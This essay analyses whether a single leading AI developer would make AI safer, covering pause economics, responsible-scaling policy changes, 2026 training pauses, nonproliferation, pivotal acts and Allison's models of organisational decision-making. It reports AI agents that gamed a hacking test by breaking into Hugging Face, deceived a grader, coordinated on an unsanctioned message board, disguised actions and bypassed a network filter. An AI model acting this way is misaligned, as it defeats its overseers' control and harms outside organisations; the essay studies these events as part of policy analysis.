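Suppose powerful AI would prevent a million deaths a month. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a month's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. An 18-month pause would have to lower it by about 0.23 percentage points. If safety research achieves anything substantial in that time, the pause is easily worth it. But a leader may still find a long pause hard to defend, because people can see who died waiting for a cure and can't identify anyone the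 pause saved.

### A promise that depends on a lead

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with their dangers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic now promises to pause only if it believes it has a significant lead. According to City AM, it also won't necessarily stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one.

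PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic argued that the careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, saw little sense in promising to act alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested no company could slow down without help from regulators.

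Anthropic says it would do more to slow down if it were further ahead, which supports the claim that a lead makes caution easier. But a company that is loosening its rules has an obvious reason to blame competitors. The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead. Two companies that are level can each decide they aren't far enough ahead to slow down, and so can a leader that suspects it has a hidden rival.

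GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The new condition creates a similar incentive, because a company is freer to continue if it doubts its own lead.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. If he is right, the change may have increased the pressure to race, because each company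 now has less reason to believe another's promise to slow down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work despite close competition. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. They also tried to deceive the program that graded them. OpenAI later paused part of the reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

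On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with outside tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training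 once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that a developer doesn't need a long lead before it will slow down. Having just learned something alarming about their own models was enough to make the companies stop some of their work. A model typically stays in first place for about seven weeks, so even a two-week pause could use up a good part of a company's lead.

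But the August pauses were short, covered only some of the companies' work, and partly overlapped, so each company had less reason to fear that the other would pull ahead. Companies also have a selfish reason to stop when their agents attack outsiders, because they risk lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September is stronger evidence of caution. But the alignment work before a handoff may require a company to pause for many months to investigate a danger that has not yet caused an incident, and the September pause doesn't show that a company would do that.

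### Amodei on slowing down while ahead

Amodei published his September essay after the attack on Hugging Face and the August pauses, but before the 20 September incident that led to OpenAI's open-ended pause. He argues that progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was getting better at building its successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He thinks that if developers had another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He expects that companies could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. In September, however, Anthropic promised to take only one of his three steps alone, which was to admit independent evaluators, and slower progress would depend on its competitors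 and governments.

The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead over China. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow China by more than safety work slows America. But the newspaper points out that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and chip controls don't increase that fear. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Chip controls could still make a reckless follower less likely to win, even if it kept racing.

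In his November essay, Amodei admits that a leader's progress "also accelerates the field", though a leader can also do more to persuade other companies to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, although Amodei concedes that a company can set one from second place. Mowshowitz agrees with him that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

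Anthropic has since slowed its releases without waiting for others. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

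A leader that pauses releases loses revenue but gives followers less to copy. As ChinaTalk notes, though, holding back finished models doesn't slow the growth of AI's abilities. It also means other companies know less about Anthropic's best models, so they may overestimate its lead and hurry to catch up.

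## Could a single leader stop dangerous capabilities from spreading?

The nonproliferation argument for a single leader requires the leader both to withhold dangerous capabilities and to stop others from developing them. A leader can withhold its own models and spend more than most on protecting them from theft, but a lead in AI doesn't by itself allow it to stop others from building dangerous systems. For example, when Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models, it kept their abilities from its customers but couldn't stop other companies from developing the same abilities.

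### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy, and that people can't un-invent a technology once they have invented it.

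As an example of a black ball, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined world, the first government to learn of the danger would probably try to keep it secret by banning nuclear physics. Physicists barred from their field would guess the reason, and scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently, so being first would give that government only a little time.

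Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or more than halves global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it's false.

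How much a leader could help depends on the danger. If a technology lets any small group kill millions, the leader has to keep it from almost everyone. If it rewards powerful states for striking first, only a few states matter, and a dominant one could restrain the others or strike first itself. A technology may also carry a risk of accident that its developers underestimate. As Bostrom points out, a careful first developer then helps only if careless ones don't soon follow, or if someone makes the world safer before they do.

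The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more and more damage. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for bombs, germs or hacking, and he warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. Tests in 2026 show AI becoming much better at cyberattacks, but they don't measure real-world damage, so they address only part of his objection.

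### More developers, more chances

The calculation for holders of an engineered microorganism applies to AI developers too. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 5 per cent, this gives the second column of the table. The other columns show what happens if the developers share some or all of their risk.

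| Developers | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Developers share a risk if they all rely on the same flawed training method or the same misleading safety test. If the flaw is dangerous, one developer is enough to reveal it, and if it's harmless, no developer fails because of it. This is why closing nine of ten companies doesn't reduce the risk in the last column. The real figure probably lies between the extremes, because AI companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff, but differ in how carefully they test and how well they guard their models.

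The formula also assumes that each developer builds only one system. A sole project that trains ten new systems, each with an independent 5 per cent risk, faces the same 40 per cent risk as ten companies that train one each. The leading companies already replace their best models several times a year. Merging them would reduce the danger only if the merged project trained fewer systems or made each one safer. It might do both, because without domestic competitors it could study each system thoroughly before training the next. But it could also be worse at safety than the companies it replaced. A single system with a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would be more dangerous than five systems from separate companies, each with an independent 5 per cent chance.

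Another assumption is that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Other developers with well-behaved AI may be able to contain a dangerous system before it does much harm. For ten developers to be as safe as one, they would have to contain about 90 per cent of failures, assuming that nobody could contain a failure by the sole developer. Containing that many is plausible for cyberattacks that defenders can detect and reverse, but much less so for engineered pandemics. People who think attack is much easier than defence therefore have a stronger reason to want few developers.

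Bostrom adds a problem that can arise even among well-meaning developers. If each can act alone and they judge the benefits and dangers slightly differently, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. He and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, nine developers may agree that publishing a model's weights is too dangerous, but the tenth can publish them anyway. Having only one developer avoids this problem, but that developer may still be too optimistic, and then nobody else can make a more careful choice.

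### Withholding a model

A leader has the most control over its own releases. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws, rather than release it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected others to develop similar abilities before long.

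One competitor did so almost at once. On 30 April, Willison reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The institute had tested both on its hardest tasks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates:

| Model | Expert-level tasks passed |
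|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees such skills increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. If so, OpenAI didn't need access to Mythos Preview to match it, and would have approached the same level even if it had only been trying to make its model better at programming.

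A less capable model may be enough for a skilled user. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, points to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that performed just as well with more scaffolding, the instructions and software that guide a model's work. Withholding the best model therefore protects least against experts, because they can get more out of a weaker one.

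Anthropic's restraint still had some value because its partners could repair their software before attackers had the same tools. Anthropic reports that with the help of Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. The institute's finding about GPT-5.5 came less than a month after the announcement, but defenders may have had longer than that because OpenAI can refuse harmful requests and close suspicious accounts. It couldn't do this if users ran the model on their own machines. Attackers get the full benefit only when an open-weight model reaches the same level, and in the institute's cyber tests such models were at least four months behind.

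Open-weight models end this period of protection because users can remove the models' safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528, an older Chinese model, obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. Anthropic cites this result in its case for a longer American lead. A longer lead would give defenders more time to prepare for each open-weight release but wouldn't prevent it.

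OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it declared on 1 September 2026 to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. It began a public rollout two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. This lets a company earn money from a model while withholding its most dangerous skill, but it also makes public safety depend on filters that users may learn to get around. Anthropic has been more cautious with Mythos. It says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release of models like Mythos would require much stronger safeguards than it or, as far as it knows, any other developer has built. OpenAI was already selling a comparable model when Anthropic published this, so the less cautious company decided what the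 public could use, regardless of which had judged the danger better.

If the leader had been a year or more ahead, no competitor could have made that choice so soon. A leader that far ahead could decide for months at a time who gets a new ability and in what order. It could start with hospitals, banks and power companies, as Anthropic intends to do with providers of essential infrastructure. But a developer can still cause harm with a model it withholds from customers, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing.

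### Guarding a model

If somebody steals a leader's models, withholding them does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, conclude that every leading American AI company is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to its secrets. They run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, and spent a year investigating how the United States could run a national superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

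Harris and Harris found weaknesses throughout the system. Data centres use components made in China, which could be built to allow spying or sabotage. China could also put pressure on researchers who have relatives or money there. Insiders had earlier told them that states regularly stole leading models' weights, and one researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no lead to lose until its AI companies are secure.

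Some of this evidence is hard to check because the report relies on anonymous sources and is partly redacted. It does cite known cases, such as a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese companies. But if China regularly obtained and used the best American weights, its public models would probably not be about seven months behind. China may keep stolen models for its intelligence services, lack the chips to make much use of them, or steal less than the insiders believe. The claim that spies have entered the companies is therefore easier to accept than the claim that America has no lead.

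Harris and Harris most fear a theft near the end of the race to superintelligence. In one scenario that people they interviewed consider a real possibility, an American company comes close to superintelligence, and China notices and steals what it needs. China then quietly sabotages the company's remaining work while Chinese developers finish building superintelligence. A leader in this position would lose the race despite having paid for most of the research.

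One project might be easier to protect than several. If three companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49 per cent. Merging them would therefore reduce the risk as long as the merged project's own chance of theft was below 49 per cent. Thieves could concentrate on that one project, but they could no longer choose the company with the weakest security. Merging would reduce the risk much less if the companies' risks were linked, for example because all three had bought the same compromised equipment.

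The benefit also depends on who is trying to steal the technology. A merged project would be a more valuable target, and China has the means and motive to try harder to steal from it. Criminals and smaller states have fewer resources, so better security is more likely to keep them out, however valuable the target. Forethought therefore thinks that centralising Western development is more likely to slow the spread of dangerous AI to other groups than to prevent theft by China. The two dangers call for different kinds of leader. Good security at a few companies may be enough to keep weapons from terrorists, but keeping a lead over China may require protection that no company has yet achieved.

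Competition can also weaken security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company knew about the danger from spies but cared more about staying ahead, though he said this was a guess. If he is right, a leader with no close competitor could more easily accept the delay that strict security causes. But it would need to start early. Some of the measures that Harris and Harris recommend take months or years to put in place, and they want the government to build a secure data centre from the ground up. If a company waited until it had a dangerous model, a lead of a few months would be too short to replace its buildings and chips.

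Tight security can also drive away talent. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) observes that AI researchers value openness and that a secretive organisation may struggle to recruit them. The leading American companies have since stopped publishing much of what they know, but they still attract researchers. A national project that excluded foreigners would lose more talent, since a large fraction of these companies' researchers are Chinese nationals. Those it turned away might take their knowledge to a competitor.

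### Stopping others from building their own

Even perfect security doesn't prevent other people from making the same discovery. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, until the Soviet Union tested its own. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet scientists, but according to Bostrom, the scientists would have succeeded without espionage within another year or two, so perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly to only five or six years. The United States had a longer lead than any AI developer has today, and it alone had the most powerful weapon in the world, but it still didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

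To keep others from building dangerous AI, a leader has to deny them something they need, persuade them to stop, or force them to. A lead can help with each of these, but is not enough on its own for any of them.

Chips are the most practical thing to deny. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine states partly because fissile material is so difficult to make. Advanced AI chips are also difficult to make, and few companies can produce them or the machines that make them. Anthropic reports that China can't yet make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, at scale, and that it lacks the most advanced equipment for printing chips. The power to deny chips comes from controlling the supply chain, which doesn't require having the best AI. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all make essential parts of that chain, so the United States needs their help to deny chips to a rival, even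 if American AI is years ahead. An American company can't impose export controls at all.

Chip controls also become less effective as AI takes less computing power to build. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times as much computing power as some group has, and better methods halve the requirement every year. The group will be able to build the system in less than seven years without buying another chip. If the requirement halves every six months, it will take just over three years. Controls can therefore give the world time to prepare its defences, but they can't keep a capability scarce indefinitely unless research into better methods stops too.

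AI Impacts describes a scenario in which unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI and individuals gain access to far more computing power. Many people might then be able to build an unsafe system before anyone has learned to build a safe one. A leader that uses its whole lead to make its own AI safe would do nothing to prevent this. It could publish its safety methods, but only people who want a safe system would use them.

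A ban is easier to enforce if others consent to it than if they resent it, but a leader has to offer them something in return. In the nuclear bargain Aschenbrenner describes, countries received peaceful technology in exchange for restraint. A leader in AI could offer access to its models or a share of the profits, and Anthropic believes that a large American lead would make China more willing to cooperate. However, letting only the leader continue requires the others to trust it never to use its advantage against them, whereas under a common limit both sides give up a dangerous system. A leader would get consent more easily if it accepted limits on itself. Inspectors would then have to verify that both sides comply, and the agreement would achieve much of what people expected the lead to achieve.

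Agreements also take time. Bostrom notes that both superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them, and that scrapping most of their warheads would have greatly reduced the threat. After decades of effort, they had agreed on only limited disarmament. With AI, the time between a clear warning and a disaster might be much shorter. For the most dangerous technologies, a single country that refuses to police its own territory could undo everyone else's work.

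If consent fails, a leader could try to use force. It would need to find every project, have the means to stop each one, and be willing to risk war. Finding projects is feasible while the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, but becomes far harder once a few ordinary computers are enough. Bostrom illustrates what control would then involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that constantly sends video and sound to an AI, which alerts officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's GDP. Cost might therefore not stop a dominant government from building such a system, which would also make that government very difficult to remove.

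Bostrom says that one superpower able to impose a solution on the rest of the world would be enough if the only aim were to prevent devastation, but he doesn't recommend this. He leaves it to others to weigh the benefit against his old worry about a singleton that goes bad. His argument shows that strong global control would be useful if the hypothesis is true, but not that an AI developer a year ahead would have such control or could get it.

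### The pivotal act

Some people hope that AI itself would give the leader the power it lacks to stop the spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, calls an action a pivotal act if it decisively improves humanity's position, mainly by stopping anyone else from building an AI that could destroy the world. His usual example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. He offers it to show how much the AI would have to accomplish, not as a plan.

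A pivotal act is meant to stop a careless follower from causing the disaster that the leader avoided. The leader would only need an AI that could carry out a single limited task and then stop, which Yudkowsky considers easier to build than one that could be trusted to govern the world. But he also argues that any AI powerful enough for the task would be dangerous without a lot of alignment work. So the leader would have to solve a large part of the alignment problem before it could safely attempt a pivotal act, and it would have to do so before its lead ran out.

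Harris and Harris make a related proposal for an American project that would develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" to stabilise relations between rival powers, and would disrupt adversaries' projects from the start. They recognise the same difficulty, since such a capability would be useless if the AI behaved unpredictably or caused serious unintended damage. They add that superintelligence may be impossible to control. If so, America could not rely on it to stop its rivals.

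Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to even planning a pivotal act. If a company plans to use its AI to shut down every other project by force, its competitors and foreign governments have good reason to treat it as a threat. They may hurry, hide their work, or try to stop the company first. Its own employees may also distrust each other, because whoever controls the AI when it is used will have power over everyone. Critch thinks supporters of pivotal acts give up too quickly on the rest of the world. He prefers to reach the same outcome through many institutions, for instance by demonstrating the danger so clearly that governments act on it.

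The dispute is largely about whether governments would respond in time. Events in 2026 give some support to each side. After AI agents attacked real organisations, companies paused some of their work and called for regulation, which suggests that visible danger can change behaviour. But the American president still opposed a slowdown, and no binding international limit followed. Yudkowsky has since moved towards supporting government action, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

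Critch's objection also applies to leaders that have no such plan. A follower can't know the leader's intentions, and it knows that a leader far enough ahead could change its mind. A longer lead also makes an attack more likely to succeed, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, which gives the follower more to fear. The leader could invite inspectors to confirm that it isn't preparing an attack. But if the inspectors also revealed how far ahead the leader was, a frightened follower might decide to act before the gap widened.

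## Does one actor coordinate more easily than many?

A limit on dangerous AI works only if every developer that could break it follows it. Ten developers would have to agree on the limit and trust each other to keep it, whereas a single developer could adopt it without negotiating with rivals. But this argument assumes that the leader acts on a single set of aims. Companies and governments often don't, though one of them may still find it easier to stop dangerous work than a group of rivals would.

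### Fewer agreements

If every pair of developers has to reach an agreement, *n* developers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Two developers need 1, five need 10 and ten need 45. If each pair has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that every pair agrees is 95 per cent for two developers, 60 per cent for five and 10 per cent for ten.

A common body can make coordination easier. If ten developers each deal with one inspectorate instead of with each other, they need 10 agreements rather than 45, and at the same odds for each agreement, the chance of securing them all rises from 10 to 60 per cent. The number of pairs of developers therefore exaggerates how hard it is to sign an agreement. It is a better guide to how much suspicion can arise afterwards, because any developer may come to believe that any other is cheating.

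A single actor also bears costs that rivals would push onto each other. Suppose one of five companies can gain $3 billion by skipping a month of testing, but doing so raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, at an expected cost of $1 billion to each company. The company skips the testing, because it gains $3 billion and loses $1 billion. If all five do the same, each gains $3 billion and loses $5 billion. A merged company would count the full $5 billion cost of skipping the testing, so it would keep testing.

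The merged company would still ignore the harm to everyone outside the industry, like the monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The merger also helps only if the people who decide about testing are responsible for the whole company's results. If the five companies become five divisions whose managers earn bonuses for their own division's results, those managers face the same temptation as before.

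### Who decides for the leader?

At least seven groups can influence whether a leading AI company pauses a training run.

| Group | Likely interest | How it can affect a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Staying ahead without causing a disaster | Order the pause or refuse it |
| Board | The company's formal purpose and legal duties | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
| Investors | A return on their money | Withhold funds or back a different chief executive |
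| Safety staff | Time to investigate | Raise the alarm, or resign |
| Product teams | A new model to sell on schedule | Argue for an exception, or delay carrying out the order |
| Government | Security, military advantage and public support | Require the pause, or threaten the company for pausing |
| AI systems | Whatever aims their training has produced | Carry out the order, misreport their work or evade controls |

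Seven groups inside one company form 21 pairs, more than the 15 formed by six companies that each act as a single unit. But the groups inside a company don't all have to agree, since an executive can overrule a product team. Whether one actor coordinates more easily than many therefore depends on how much of the internal disagreement its leaders can settle.

### Three explanations of a pause

The political scientist Graham Allison examined the unitary-actor assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba, and blockaded the island. Most analysts explained such events by asking what goal each country was pursuing, as if it were one person. Allison considered this a useful shorthand, but pointed out that a government is a collection of large organisations and political actors.

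Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game that an observer can follow only on a screen. The moves could come from one player trying to win, as the observer would naturally assume, from several organisations each moving their own pieces by routine, or from several players bargaining over every move. One of those bargaining players might let the side lose a knight because this makes his own rook more important. Allison turns these possibilities into three models. Each gives a different account of what a company would do if a test during a training run showed signs of scheming.

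In the rational actor model, the leading company has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's outcome. It pauses if the reduction in risk is worth more than the lost time. If it carries on, we can infer that it considers the danger small or its lead too short. Most mathematical models of AI races treat developers this way, which is why a longer lead can directly increase safety in those models.

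In the organisational process model, the company's behaviour comes from departments that follow existing procedures, which limits its leaders' options. China's leaders, for example, could enter the Korean War in 1950 only because they already had an army that could get there. An AI company may have a rehearsed procedure for restarting a training run after a hardware fault, but none for pausing one while researchers investigate the model. Continuing the run is then the easiest course, even if the executives are worried.

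A single actor's leaders can respond to a warning only if it reaches them. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the commander of the American Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, and news of Japanese ship movements. Allison's organisational process model explains the failure to anticipate the attack by the routines through which the navy handled such information. If we treat the United States as one person instead, we have to suspect mass incompetence or a plot. At an AI developer, an alarming test result can similarly end up in a monthly report that nobody reads until the training run is over.

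Departments also defend their share of the budget. The US Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first budget because its share of defence spending fell, although it received about 4 per cent more money. A product team might object just as strongly to a pause that moved chips to safety research, even if the company bought enough new chips that the team had more than before.

Allison concludes that leaders can disturb large organisations but can't control them. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the navy was like punching a feather bed, because it always returned to its old shape. Allison argues that dramatic change comes only after major crises. The pauses of 2026 fit this pattern, because they followed attacks by AI agents on real organisations. They also fit the rational actor model, since the companies had learned something new about their AI models.

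In the bureaucratic politics model, a pause is the outcome of bargaining. The National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* says that officials "stand where they sit", meaning that the policies they favor reflect their jobs. Safety researchers might ask for three months and the product team might offer two weeks, while the chief executive mainly wants to prevent resignations. The company might then announce a one-month pause that covers some of its runs, although nobody thinks one month is the right length. A longer lead weakens the product team's argument that a rival is about to overtake the company, but the team still has other reasons to hurry, such as revenue.

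Allison presents his claims about organisations as tendencies with many exceptions. He also chose a case that should have suited the rational actor model, because a small group made the decision while the whole nation was under threat. He later expanded the work into a book, *Essence of Decision*. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that the book's revised edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves the conceptual problems of the original. The three models are therefore more useful for finding where a pause could fail than for predicting whether it will.

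### Splits in practice

The best-known split inside an AI company occurred at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

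The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last. They weren't trying to pause a training run, but a board that ordered a pause could face a similar employee revolt. The employees had so much influence because they could work elsewhere. They would have had less if OpenAI had been the only AI developer, so a sole leader might be easier to command than OpenAI was, which would help a reckless chief executive as much as a careful board.

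A company and its government can also come into conflict. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the company had refused to let its products be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out his threat to label the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also wanted the Pentagon's suppliers, and the companies that work with them, to stop doing business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

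The government was divided as well. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's move in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a Pentagon declaration that Anthropic was a risk. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official insisted a few days later that the company was still a designated risk.

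On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, because a different department ordered it to, not because it had decided they were unsafe. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied.

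The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in making the problem look small. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but obeyed it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the directive came from the Commerce Department and that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

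Allison's organisational process model may explain the odd form of the order. The Commerce Department already had export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology by nationality. They are poorly suited to a jailbreak, which an American can use as easily as a foreigner. Within four months, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its models too much, and the Commerce Department had made it withdraw two models for fear that they were too easy to misuse. A rational actor could have reasons for both decisions, but two departments with different responsibilities are a simpler explanation.

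### OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that a developer and its AI systems may not act as a single actor. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the behaviour of the agents involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and intended each to work alone. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat. Agents then found they could leave messages for each other on a shared system. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board within a few days, and about 700 joined the attack.

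The agents quickly divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed parts of their work on. Agents used labels such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with each other. Some accepted a high risk of failing their own task to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. They didn't always coordinate well, and some of their efforts ended in conflict.

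OpenAI had therefore lost unity, both because its agents were working towards something the company didn't want and because they were sometimes working against each other. Yet the agents cooperated well enough to be dangerous. Of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. METR found that they mostly hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that they had a general tendency to help their peers.

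The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked at little beyond a single week, and left much of the analysis to AI that often made mistakes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cheating together on a test is very different from resisting a company's decisions in general. But a company that relies on AI for most of its research would also rely on it to carry out a pause and report truthfully that it had done so. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained actions that an agent had disguised, although all the examples they saw were small tests.

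### An international project

An international project is the hardest case for the assumption that a project acts as a single actor, because its members remain separate states. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes to address this by giving America's partners real influence over only a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

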